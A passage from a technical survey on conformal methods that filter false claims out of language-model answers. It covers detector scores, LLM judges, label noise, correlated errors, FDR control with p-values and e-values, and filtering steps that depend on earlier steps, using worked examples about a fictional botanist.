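A detector can rank most claims well and still be nearly as useless as random numbers. Suppose again that each answer has two false claims. A detector scores every true claim above every false one, except that in a fifth of answers it gives one false claim the highest possible score. Its AUROC is 0.9, because only a tenth of false claims outrank the true ones. But at a 10% target, the cut-off has to rise to the highest possible score, and the filter deletes every claim.

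A second detector gives true claims scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and false claims scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but the cut-off is about 0.47, so the filter keeps 53% of the true claims. AUROC averages over all pairs of true and false claims, whereas the cut-off for the any-error rate depends only on the highest-scoring false claim in each answer.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, criticise Mohri and Hashimoto's method because a mistake in one score can change an answer's safe cut-off completely, while the scores of its other claims have no effect. If the false claim about Vienna had scored 0.97 instead of 0.74, the safe cut-off for the Varga answer would have removed all five claims.

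Long answers can contain more false claims, which makes a high-scoring one more likely. If each false claim independently has a 1% chance of scoring above 0.95, an answer with two false claims has a 2% chance of having at least one above that score, and an answer with twenty has an 18% chance. A cut-off of 0.95 would meet a 10% target for the short answers but not for the long ones.

### Asking a language model for the score

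Chen and colleagues tested many ways of prompting a language model to score claims. GPT-5 nano wrote the answers, and open models scored each claim, usually with a reference text in the prompt. Numeric scores worked better than yes-or-no verdicts, and averaging five responses worked better than using one. Telling the scorer to reason step by step or to highlight the evidence did not reliably help. Giving it the reference text helped, especially at strict targets.

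Yes-or-no verdicts work poorly as scores because they leave only three options when calibrating the filter: keep every claim, keep the claims marked "yes", or keep nothing. If well over 10% of answers contain a false claim marked "yes", a filter with a 10% error target must keep nothing. Averaging several verdicts produces intermediate scores, which allow more cut-offs.

Larger scorers were not reliably better. The bigger Llama models from Meta kept more true claims, but the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, sometimes beat much larger ones. At a 95% target, it preserved useful answers as well as the 32-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not consistently beat gpt-oss-20b.

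Small entailment models matched or outperformed these scorers on biographies. The best of them has only 184 million parameters and compares each claim with the whole reference text. But on mathematics problems, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. This may be because a step in a calculation can be correct even if no passage in the reference text implies it.

Chen and colleagues say that gpt-oss-20b takes over 100 times as much computation to run as the entailment model. But by their own estimates for 2,000 word fragments, gpt-oss-20b takes about 29 times as much and Qwen3-8B about 67 times as much. Taking several responses from the language model for each claim would widen the gap.

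These comparisons overstate how well scorers that use a reference text would work in practice, because Chen and colleagues assume that the text contains the information needed to answer the question, and a real search system sometimes retrieves the wrong page. Even with the right page, all the scorers deleted many true claims at strict targets.

### Signals from inside the model

*IntroConformal* compares four scores for claims that models make about images. The first comes from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches a picture. The second is the average probability that the model gives to the words of the claim. The third measures how similar the model's activations in its middle layers are to those in its last layers, on the theory that they drift apart when the model invents something. For the fourth, the model gets the image and the claim again, with a question asking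 whether the claim is true, and the score is

P(Yes)/(P(Yes) + P(No)).

This method gets a continuous score from a yes-or-no question by using the probabilities of the two answer words instead of the word the model would output. It needs one extra pass through the model per claim and access to the output probabilities.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, describing everyday scenes and then close-ups of birds, cars and dogs. The calibration limits the average fraction of false claims to 17% with 90% confidence.

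| Score | Scenes: AUROC | Scenes: empty answers | Close-ups: AUROC | Close-ups: empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.631 | 57% | 0.655 | 61% |
| Word probability | 0.611 | 74% | 0.652 | 83% |
| Agreement between layers | 0.556 | 64% | 0.536 | 91% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.819 | 25% | 0.765 | 78% |

On everyday scenes, the probability of "Yes" ranked claims best for all five models tested, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.82. No other score exceeded 0.63, and agreement between layers was slightly worse than chance for one model. But on the close-ups, filtering by the probability of "Yes" left more of LLaVA's answers empty than filtering by CLIP did, even though the probability of "Yes" had the better AUROC.

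A filter can also delete mostly true claims even when the share of empty answers is low. When claims were scored by the probability of "Yes", the filter left none of Qwen3-VL-8B's scene descriptions empty, but only about 12% of the claims it deleted were false.

Agreement between layers is computed with a fixed formula, but a classifier trained on labelled examples can extract more information from activations. Obeso and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 25,000 labelled answers for each of their two main models. On long factual answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simplest classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87. The best one, which also makes small changes to the language model itself, reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, reached 0.71.

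*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports the opposite ordering. In all six tested models with more than 410 million parameters, the largest with 7 billion, the confidence in the model's output detected false statements better than classifiers trained on activations, by up to 0.157 AUROC. Answer length may explain part of the disagreement. In Obeso and colleagues' tests on short trivia answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the uncertainty in the model's next word gave an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the simplest classifier. Classifiers trained only on short answers also scored about 0.10 lower on long ones.

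A classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many errors. Obeso and colleagues' best classifier caught 72% of the fabricated names, dates and citations when set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported ones. If an answer contains five fabrications and the classifier catches each independently at that rate, it has a 19% chance of catching all five. When they used the classifier to withhold doubtful answers to short factual questions, a meaningful reduction in errors meant losing about half of the correct answers.

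The classifiers also target fabricated details, but many errors connect real things incorrectly. In the claim about Varga's doctorate, Vienna and its university are real, and only their connection to the doctorate is fabricated.

### Combining scores

Different models make different mistakes, so an average of their scores can rank claims better than any single score. Noh and colleagues asked three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3) for the probability that each claim was true, and the models caught mostly different false claims. They then took a weighted average of the scores, choosing weights that let through as few false claims as possible while still passing a fixed share of the true ones. On medical answers, a plain average retained more claims than a single model's scores, and the weighted average retained even more.

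The table shows retention for the complete method, called MACI, and for Mohri and Hashimoto's filter at a 90% target. Both filtered the same answers, written mainly by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

| Dataset | Mohri and Hashimoto's filter | MACI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2% | 50% |
| Biographies | 1% | 25% |
| Questions from experts | 13% | 15% |

The improvement can't all be credited to the ensemble, because MACI also multiplies the scores of the claims it keeps and sets separate thresholds for different groups of questions. The baseline is also unusually weak here. In Mohri and Hashimoto's own tests, their filter kept about half of the claims in biographies at an 80% target, but in Noh and colleagues' tests it kept 2%.

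Noh and colleagues also proved a link between accurate scores and retention. They compare a detector's scores with the true probabilities and call the average squared difference *E*. If few claims have true probabilities close to the threshold *τ*, the difference between the retention with the detector and the retention with the true probabilities is at most

*C* × *E*^(β/(β+2)),

where *C* is a constant and β is larger when fewer claims lie near *τ*. With β = 1, cutting *E* to an eighth halves this limit. However, a large *E* doesn't prove that retention is poor, because inaccurate scores can still rank the claims well.

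### How far scores fall short of a perfect ranking

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how much accuracy a system loses by ranking its answers imperfectly. If the system is right in a fraction *a* of all cases, a perfect ranking would put those cases first. Answering only the top fraction *c* of cases would then give an accuracy of 1 if *c* is at most *a*, and *a*/*c* if *c* is larger. The *selective-classification gap* is this ideal accuracy minus the system's actual accuracy at the same *c*.

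Three of Varga's five claims are true, so *a* is 0.6. Keeping the three highest-scoring claims gives an accuracy of 2/3, where a perfect ranking would give 1, so the gap is 0.33. Keeping four gives 3/4, the same as a perfect ranking, so the gap is zero.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five causes: cases that can't be decided from the available information, a model too weak to learn the task, scores in the wrong order, chance variation in small samples, and practical problems such as incomplete training or distribution shift. Their experiments mostly involve image classifiers. On one set of photographs in 100 categories, rescaling the confidence scores made them much better calibrated but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because averaging changes the order of the scores.

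They also describe how a developer can test whether a better ranking is possible by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the existing confidence score does, the score is missing information that could improve the ranking.

If claims from all answers were ranked with every true claim above every false one, a claim filter would never have to delete a true claim. The true claims it does delete are therefore due to errors in the ranking or in the labels used to set the cut-off.

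### When a model decides what is true

Checking thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so the calibration labels often come from another language model, called a judge. Rehman and Yeh list both correct labels and exchangeability as assumptions of the guarantee. If the labels come from a judge, calibration limits how often a filtered answer contains a claim the judge would label false. If the judge labeled every claim true, the filter could keep them all and still meet this limit.

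To see what follows for the true any-error rate, consider a filtered answer that contains at least one claim that is really false. Either the judge would reject some claim in the answer, or it would pass them all, including the false one. The first case has a probability of at most α, so

true any-error rate ≤ α + P(the answer keeps a false claim that the judge would pass).

Calibration does not reduce the second term, because it treats the false claims that the judge misses as true. The term can be large if the judge and the detector make the same mistakes, for example because both rely on the same language model. The claims that the judge misses then also tend to get high scores.

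Obeso and colleagues planted 904 factual errors in Wikipedia passages to measure how many a judge would miss. Their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, caught 80.6% of them. If a judge misses false claims at the same rate and unfiltered answers contain two false claims on average, it misses about 0.39 per answer. If the filter keeps a quarter of these missed claims, up to 9.7% of answers contain one, and a system with a 10% target could have a true any-error rate of nearly 20%.

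Most studies report only how often the judge agrees with people.

| Study | Judge | What people checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5 nano | 200 claims from biographies | 76.5% and 77.0% (two students) |
| Obeso and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet with web search | 50 names, dates and similar details | 84% |
| *IntroConformal* | GPT-5.4 | 372 claims about images | 86% |

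Chen and colleagues' two students agreed on only 73% of the claims, so the judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. But because the students disagreed about so many claims, an any-error rate that is low by one student's labels could be high by the other's.

Agreement rates are also a poor guide to the second term in the formula. If 10% of claims are false, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a perfect fact-checker 90% of the time while missing every false claim. The second term depends on the share of false claims that the judge passes and how many of those survive the filter. A developer can measure it directly by having people check a random sample of filtered answers. If 299 such answers contain no false claim that the judge passed, the second term is below 1% with 95% confidence.

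### Random errors and one-sided errors

Random mistakes in the labels usually make the filter stricter. *IntroConformal* tests this by flipping some of the calibration labels for LLaVA's scene descriptions and measuring the result against the original labels.

| Labels flipped | Average false-claim fraction | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 68% |
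| 15% | below 0.1% | 77% |

Some flipped labels make high-scoring true claims look like errors, and the cut-off rises to remove them. Badshah and colleagues found the same pattern for a model that picks the better of two responses. The error rate stayed below the 10% target at every noise level, but with 20% of the labels flipped, many of their systems answered almost nothing.

The any-error rate is especially sensitive to wrong labels. If an answer has ten true claims and each has a 5% chance of being labelled false, the answer has a 40% chance of appearing to contain an error. Careful labelling can therefore keep a lot of text from being removed, even when the guarantee would hold without it.

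Neither experiment covers a judge whose mistakes are mostly in one direction. For example, a judge that accepts popular misconceptions labels false claims as true without making offsetting errors on true ones, which lowers the cut-off. *IntroConformal* acknowledges that this bias could make the filter too permissive.

Dropping truth labels changes what the guarantee covers. In *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) score whole responses by their similarity to other responses to the same question. Their basic method guarantees that a new response will usually count as typical, but a mistake that the model repeats in every response also counts as typical. A second method needs reference answers only during calibration, and then filters out the worse responses without them. It measures quality by how similar the start of a response is to a reference answer, so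 a response with one wrong date can still score well.

### Mistakes in splitting

The judge and the detector assess only the claims that the splitter produces. If the splitter turns "may have been born in Hungary" into "was born in Hungary", they check a claim that the model never made. If the splitter misses a fact, a system that rebuilds the text from the list of claims loses that fact, while one that deletes rejected passages from the original text may leave it in unchecked.

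Using the same splitter for calibration and for new questions protects the guarantee for the list of claims, but doesn't ensure that the list matches the original text. Chen and colleagues prompt the splitter to name the subject of every claim and avoid pronouns, so that each claim makes sense on its own. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) replaces the language model with fixed rules, which always split the same text in the same way and take as little as 0.2% of the time needed to write the answer. Fixed rules make results easier to reproduce, but they can make the same mistake every time. The agreement rates for claims in the table of judges don't include splitting errors, because people checked claims that a model had already separated.

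### Claims that nobody can check

Some claims have no evidence for or against them. Suppose the Varga biography also includes the claim that Varga enjoyed mountain walks, which has a score of 0.93 but appears in no source. If this claim is labelled false, the safe cut-off rises from 0.74 to 0.93, and the claim that Varga was born in Hungary (0.90) is removed. If it is labelled true, the cut-off stays at 0.74 and the reader sees a claim that nobody has verified.

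Obeso and colleagues count details as fabricated when their judge finds too little information, and Rehman and Yeh accept only supported claims. These strict rules limit unsupported claims as well as false ones, but they remove more text about obscure people, whose biographies contain many true details that no accessible source confirms. Leaving unconfirmed claims out of the calibration set would avoid this loss, but the guarantee would no longer cover them, and the filter can't identify them in use.

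## Errors that occur together in the same answer

False claims often come in clusters. If a language model confuses Ilona Varga with another botanist, it may get her birthplace, university and prize wrong in one answer and make no mistakes in the next. The any-error rate depends on this clustering, so it can't be calculated from the accuracy of individual claims alone.

Suppose that every answer has ten claims and each claim is 95% likely to be true.

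| How the errors occur | All ten claims true | Any-error rate | Expected false-claim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| All ten claims true or false together | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Never two in the same answer | 50% | 50% | 5% |

The 60% is 0.95¹⁰. In the last row, no two errors occur in the same answer, so the ten 5% chances of an error add up to 50%. This is the worst case, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. The expected fraction of false claims is 5% in every row.

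For a 90% chance that all ten claims in an answer are true, each claim must be 99% likely to be true in the worst case and 98.95% likely if the claims are independent. If the claims are either all true or all false, 90% is enough. The worst-case requirement is therefore barely stricter than the one for independent claims, but both are far too strict when errors strongly tend to occur together.

### The answer as the unit of calibration

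Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee holds however the claims in an answer depend on each other, because the proof depends only on how whole answers rank by their safe cut-offs. A safe cut-off of 0.74 has the same effect whether it comes from one false claim or six related ones.

Dependence between errors does affect how much text the filter keeps. In the example with ten claims, if all the errors fall in 5% of answers, a developer who tolerates errors in 10% of answers doesn't need to filter anything. If the same number of errors is spread over half of all answers, the filter has to remove every false claim from at least four-fifths of those answers, and it will also delete many true claims.

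The answers must still be exchangeable. If a developer collects five answers to each calibration question, the five probably share mistakes, and they resemble one another more than they resemble the answer to a new question. The developer can solve this by drawing one of the five at random for each question.

### Counting claims as if they were independent

Some methods calibrate on individual claims instead. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) filters claims about images. It assumes the labelled claims are independent or exchangeable and calculates an exact binomial limit on the share of kept claims that are false. This limit is too low if the calibration set contains several claims about the same image and their errors are related.

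Suppose a developer has 100 answers with 20 claims each, and 80 of these 2,000 claims are false. Suppose also that errors in the same answer have a correlation of 0.3, which means that finding one false claim raises the chance that another claim in that answer is false from 4% to about 33%. For *n* claims in groups of *m* with a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ) = 2,000/(1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 300.

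The 2,000 labels estimate the error rate about as precisely as 300 independent ones would. With 80 errors in 2,000 independent claims (4%), the binomial upper limit at 95% confidence is 4.8%, so the developer would certify an error rate below 5%. With 12 errors in 300 claims, also 4%, the limit is 6.4%.

Labelling more claims per answer hardly helps. At the same correlation, 40 claims from each of the 100 answers would be as informative as about 315 independent claims. Five claims from each of 400 answers would be as informative as about 900 independent claims, and the developer would still label only 2,000 claims.

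Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves that in large samples the same formula describes how much a cut-off varies when it is set at a percentile of pooled scores. The formula uses the correlation between whether one score exceeds the cut-off and whether another score from the same group does, which can differ from the correlation between the scores themselves. For example, suppose each group has two scores, where the first is a uniform random number *U* between 0 and 1 and the second is either *U* or 1 − *U* with equal probability. The scores are uncorrelated, but for a cut-off at 0.9 the correlation in the formula is 4/9, which makes the variance 44% higher than it would be with independent scores.

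The effective sample size therefore depends on the cut-off. Noonan tested this with the scores of a program that finds names in text, sampling whole documents until they contained about 1,000 sentences. These sentences were equivalent to 217 independent ones for a cut-off at the median and 621 for a cut-off at the 95th percentile.

Pooling also loses the exact guarantee of split conformal prediction. Suppose a developer wants a cut-off above the scores of 90% of false claims. The 15 calibration answers contain 20 false claims each, and all the false claims in an answer have the same score. The usual formula picks the 271st-lowest of the 300 pooled scores, which belongs to the 14th-lowest answer. The false claims in a new answer have only a 14/16 (87.5%) chance of scoring below it. Treating each answer as one unit would instead set the cut-off at the highest score and raise that chance to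 15/16 (93.75%).

Putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent data doesn't restore the guarantee. Noonan offers a separate limit that holds for any dependence within groups, but it needs many groups. With groups of equal size and 95% confidence, it adds a safety margin of √(log 20/(2*b*)) to the target percentile, where *b* is the number of groups. If each answer is a group, 100 answers give a margin of 12 percentage points, so a 90% target would require deleting every claim. A finite cut-off at that target requires just over 150 answers.

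### Testing each claim

Multiple testing is another way to handle many claims at once. The filter treats each claim as false by default and keeps it only if there is enough evidence against that assumption. The usual target is the false discovery rate (FDR), which here is the expected fraction of kept claims that are false.

The evidence can take the form of a conformal p-value, which measures how often false claims score as high as the new one:

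*p* = (1 + number of false calibration claims with at least this score)/(*n* + 1).

Suppose the developer draws one labelled claim at random from each of 99 calibration answers. If four of these claims are false and score at least 0.74, the claim that Varga took her doctorate in Vienna has a p-value of 5/100, or 0.05. If the new claim is exchangeable with the calibration claims, the probability that it is false and has a p-value of at most *t* is no more than *t*.

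Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure for limiting the FDR in 1995. It sorts the *m* p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most α*k*/*m*, and keeps the first *k* claims. The table compares its p-value limits for the Varga answer at α = 0.1 with those of two alternatives.

| Claim | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit | e-value needed |
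|---|---|---|---|---|
| botanist | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 50 |
| born in Hungary | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.018 | 25 |
| doctorate in Vienna (false) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.026 | 16.7 |
| alpine mosses | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.035 | 12.5 |
| gold medal (false) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.044 | 10 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the first three claims, including the false one about Vienna. The older Bonferroni correction keeps only claims with a p-value of at most α/*m*, here 0.02, so it would keep only "botanist". But it limits the any-error rate however the claims depend on each other.

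Because the Benjamini–Hochberg limit rises with the number of claims kept, strong claims make it easier for weak ones to pass. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call this "hitchhiking" in *Generalized Boundary FDR Control under Arbitrary Dependence* (2026). If the model pads the biography with five claims as safe as "Varga was a person", each with a p-value of 0.01, the procedure keeps nine of the ten claims and removes only the one about the gold medal. In a genetic dataset they examined with a 20% target, up to eight of the last ten findings admitted could be false. The procedure they propose limits the probability that the weakest *k* findings are all false.

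### What protection against dependence costs

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires the p-values to be independent or positively dependent in a particular sense. In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed that the guarantee holds under any dependence if α is divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of claims. The divisor is about 2.3 for five claims, 3.6 for 20 and 5.2 for 100, so a 10% target for an answer with 20 claims becomes 2.8%.

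In the Varga answer, no p-value meets the corrected limits, so the filter deletes every claim. The correction also requires more labels, because a conformal p-value can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1). To keep even one of 20 claims, Benjamini–Hochberg needs at least 199 calibration claims from separate answers, and Benjamini–Yekutieli needs at least 719.

An e-value is a different measure of evidence. It is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim is false, so a high value is evidence that the claim is true. *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values* (Sun and Wang, 2026) describes the e-BH procedure, which Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas proposed in 2022. The procedure finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th highest e-value is at least *m*/(α*k*), and keeps the *k* claims with the highest e-values.

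If the procedure keeps *K* claims, each of them has an e-value of at least *m*/(α*K*). Each false claim among them adds 1/*K* to the false-claim fraction, which is therefore at most α/*m* times that claim's e-value. The e-value of a false claim has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most *m* false claims, so the expected fraction is at most α. The proof only adds expected values, so it holds under any dependence between the claims.

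The number of claims the filter keeps depends on how the developer constructs the e-values. A simple method is to fix a number *t* in advance and give each claim an e-value of 1/*t* if its p-value is at most *t*, and 0 otherwise. With *t* = 0.05, three of Varga's claims have an e-value of 20, which is above the required 16.7, so the filter keeps all three. With *t* = 0.01, it keeps one claim. With *t* = 0.09, four claims have an e-value of 11.1, which is below the required 12.5, so the filter keeps none.

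Better procedures recover some of this loss. Sun and Wang discuss "closed" versions of e-BH, some of which never keep fewer claims than the original and sometimes keep more. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) notes that conformal p-values tend to be more conservative than ideal p-values, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure may select few items even without a correction for dependence.

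Dhillon, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, attach e-values to a language model's outputs so that a user can set the error tolerance after seeing the results. With p-values, setting the tolerance this late can invalidate the guarantee. The e-value guarantee instead limits a measure of error designed for tolerances chosen afterwards.

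### One calibration set for many tests

Conformal p-values depend on one another even if the new items don't, because they all use the same calibration set. If this set contains unusually few false items with high scores, every p-value will be too low. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès which shows that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR without any correction if the calibration items and the new items are exchangeable.

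*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies this result to whole answers. In one example, a model writes reports on a batch of chest X-rays, and the system selects which ones can go straight to doctors. Part of the labelled data is used to train a predictor of how well a report will match an expert's, and the rest is used to calculate conformal p-values. The system accepts the reports selected by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and leaves the others to human experts. On average, at most a share α of the accepted reports fall short of the required quality.

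The theorem requires each new report to be exchangeable with the calibration reports, given all the other new reports. Independent draws from one source and random draws without replacement both meet this condition. Each report counts as a single unit, so errors within it can depend on each other in any way, but the system can only accept or reject the whole report. Gui and colleagues see an advantage in leaving the text unchanged, since deleting claims can make an answer vague.

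The theorem is harder to apply to claims, because two claims about Varga are related in a way that claims from different answers are not. Lee and Ren (2025) study this problem for grouped data in general in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*. They draw one item at random from each calibration group, as in the Varga example above, and show that each p-value is then valid by itself. But they also give an example in which applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these p-values produces a false discovery rate substantially above its target.

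Their solution uses e-values with a separate threshold for each new group. For the Varga answer, the method chooses a score threshold from the calibration data and the claims in *other* new answers. Each of Varga's claims that passes it gets the e-value

(*n* + 1)/(1 + number of false calibration claims that pass),

and the rest get 0. With 99 calibration answers and one false claim passing, the e-value is 50. If the batch contains 200 claims and α is 0.1, the filter needs at least 40 claims with e-values this high before it can keep any of them. Lee and Ren recommend choosing the thresholds for a slightly stricter target, such as 9% instead of 10%, so that e-values are less likely to fall just short and leave nothing selected.

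Drawing one claim per calibration answer makes the result depend on which claims are drawn. A second version, which uses all the calibration claims and gives each answer the same total weight, is more stable but tends to select slightly fewer items.

Both versions limit the fraction of false claims among all those selected from a batch, so a single answer could still be mostly wrong. They also need a batch, which someone asking a chatbot one question doesn't supply. *Conformal Selection for Hierarchical Streaming Data* (2026) adapts the approach to items that arrive one at a time, combining evidence from each item's own group with evidence from other groups.

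These methods also assume that items within a group are exchangeable and that the group's size gives no information about them. Shuffling the claims in each answer satisfies the first assumption but not the second. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that the share of true claims gradually falls as answers get longer, so the number of claims is related to whether they are true. One explanation it considers is that early errors lead to later ones.

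*Conformal Policy Control* avoids these assumptions by again treating each answer as the unit. It calculates the fraction of false claims in each calibration answer and limits the average of these fractions, so the claims within an answer can depend on each other in any way. However, the fraction can rise when the cut-off rises, which rules out the simplest form of conformal risk control.

Multiple testing can also combine several detectors. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025), each test uses a different score for the same output. These scores are closely related, so the method uses a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that allows for dependence.

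### Multiplying the scores

MACI, the method of Noh and colleagues, still treats the whole answer as the unit, but applies the cut-off to a running product of the claims' scores instead of to each score. It sorts the claims from the highest score to the lowest and multiplies the scores one by one. For the Varga answer, the products are 0.95, 0.855, 0.633, 0.418 and 0.125. The filter keeps claims as long as the product is at least a threshold τ, so τ = 0.8 keeps two claims and τ = 0.6 keeps three.

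The product rule is stricter for long answers. If an answer has ten claims that all score 0.95, an ordinary cut-off of 0.90 keeps all ten. With τ = 0.8, the product rule keeps only four, because 0.95⁴ is 0.81 and 0.95⁵ is 0.77.

If the scores were true probabilities and the claims were independent, the product would be the probability that all the kept claims are true. Noh and colleagues show that the product rule would then keep as many claims as possible for a given any-error rate, provided it sometimes kept one more claim. At τ = 0.8, the two claims kept in the Varga answer have an 85.5% chance of both being true, which is higher than required. The filter therefore adds the third claim about a quarter of the time, which lowers the overall chance of no errors to exactly 80%.

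Real scores and claims don't meet these conditions. If ten claims are either all true or all false, and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 95%, but the product of their probabilities is 0.60. The guarantee still holds because MACI sets τ using calibration answers rather than directly from the target. For each calibration answer, it finds the lowest threshold at which every kept claim is true, which for the Varga answer is just above 0.633, ignoring the random addition. It then ranks these thresholds the way Mohri and Hashimoto rank safe cut-offs.

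The proof requires only that the answers are exchangeable and that raising τ never adds a claim, so the assumption of independence affects only how close the filter comes to the best possible retention. If the products are far too low, as in the example with ten linked claims, many answers will be free of errors even at a low τ, and calibration will tend to choose a lower threshold. A calibrated τ of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the kept claims have a 60% chance of all being true.

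Noh and colleagues compared MACI with Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on medical answers with a 90% target. Both methods used the same scores, based on agreement between repeated answers. MACI kept 36% to 49% of the claims, depending on how risky the answer looked, while the older filter kept 1% to 3%. Part of this difference may come from MACI's use of a separate threshold for each risk group.

Two other ways of combining the claims' scores also came close to the error target. At the 90% target, one of them retained as much as the product did for low-risk and medium-risk answers, but 36% rather than the product's 41% for high-risk answers. The exact formula therefore seems to matter less than using more than one claim's score.

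It is also unclear whether the experiments used the same rule that the theory analyses. The main text multiplies the scores from the highest down, but the implementation appendix multiplies one minus each score, starting from the lowest. The validity proof covers any rule that removes more claims as the threshold tightens, but the argument that retention is the best possible applies only to the version in the main text.

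Noh and colleagues also tested whether showing the scoring models all the claims in an answer at once would help them account for relationships between claims. Error rates and retention were similar to those from scoring each claim alone, and the researchers concluded that scoring claims separately is good enough in practice. The test doesn't show that the errors are independent, because the models still gave each claim its own score instead of estimating the probability that a whole group of claims is true.

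## Claims that rest on other claims

A reader can check most facts in a biography one at a time. In a calculation, each step also has to follow from earlier ones, so deleting a step can leave later steps true but unsupported.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter standard for answers whose claims rest on other claims. An ordered list of claims has *coherent factuality* if each claim follows from the question, accepted knowledge and the claims before it. What counts as accepted depends on the question. For example, the irrationality of √2 can normally be stated without proof, but not when the task is to prove it. A valid deduction meets this standard even if it is irrelevant to the question.

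### Filtering with a dependency graph

The filter needs a *dependency graph*, in which arrows run from each claim to the claims that rely on it. A claim's *ancestors* are the claims it relies on, directly or through other claims. The filter first deletes the claims that score at or below the cut-off, then deletes any remaining claim that has lost an ancestor.

Suppose a botanist has 12 trays with 8 moss samples each, and a quarter of the samples die. Storing each surviving sample costs €2, and each tray weighs 3 kg. A user asks what the storage costs and how much the trays weigh. The model's answer has five claims.

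| Claim | Relies on | Score | Lowest score among the claim and its ancestors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 12 × 8 = 96 samples | – | 0.95 | 0.95 | true |
| 2. A quarter of 96 is 24, so 24 died | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | true |
| 3. That leaves 96 − 24 = 72 | 1, 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 | true |
| 4. Storage costs 72 × 2 = €148 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 | false (€144) |
| 5. The trays weigh 12 × 3 = 36 kg | – | 0.75 | 0.75 | true |

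An ordinary filter needs a cut-off of 0.80 to remove the false claim about cost. It then keeps claims 1 and 3, and the reader sees 24 subtracted from 96 without learning where the 24 came from.

With the graph, the filter keeps a claim only if the claim and all its ancestors score above the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.65 is then enough to remove the false claim, because claim 4 can't stay without claim 2. The filter keeps claims 1 and 5, which are coherent, and the reader learns the weight of the trays, which the ordinary filter deleted.

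A developer could instead set the cut-off as usual and then delete every remaining claim that rests on a deleted one. In the example, this leaves only claim 1. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried this, the error rate often fell further below the target than necessary, because the calibration had not accounted for the false claims removed in the second step.

They also tried averaging each claim's score with the median score of the claims that rely on it. This raises the score of a doubtful step if the model is confident about what it built on that step. Claim 2, for example, would rise from 0.65 to 0.75. Here the adjustment makes the result worse, because it also raises the score of claim 4, which is false, so the cut-off has to rise to 0.75, which deletes the tray weight. On real problems, however, this version kept the most text at strict targets, always at least 40% of the claims.

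### Which half of the guarantee needs a correct graph

To calibrate the filter, the developer finds a safe cut-off for each calibration answer. This is the lowest cut-off for which the remaining claims are coherent both there and at every higher cut-off. An answer with five claims has at most six filtered versions to check. The developer then picks one of these safe cut-offs using the usual conformal formula. A new answer filtered at that cut-off is coherent with probability at least 1 − α.

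This lower limit requires only that the questions and answers are exchangeable. The guarantee holds even if the graph is wrong, because an error in the graph shows up in the labels. Suppose the graph lacks the arrow from claim 2 to claim 3. A cut-off of 0.80 would then leave claim 3 without its support, and a labeller would mark the result as incoherent. The safe cut-off would rise to 0.90, and the answer would lose some text.

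The upper limit, 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), shows that the filter isn't much stricter than necessary, but it holds only if the graphs are correct. Any set that includes all the ancestors of its claims must be coherent unless it contains an error, and adding claims to an incoherent set must never make it coherent. The proof also assumes that every unfiltered answer contains an error.

The lower limit is independent of the graph only if labellers judge the filtered versions directly. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used a less laborious method, in which labellers judge each claim once, assuming that its ancestors in the graph are true. With this method, a missing arrow can go unnoticed. On competition mathematics problems, a filter calibrated with these per-claim labels still met its targets when the researchers tested it against labels of the filtered versions. On FELM, a set of reasoning problems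 for which they had only per-claim labels, the error rates were slightly off target.

### Results on mathematics problems

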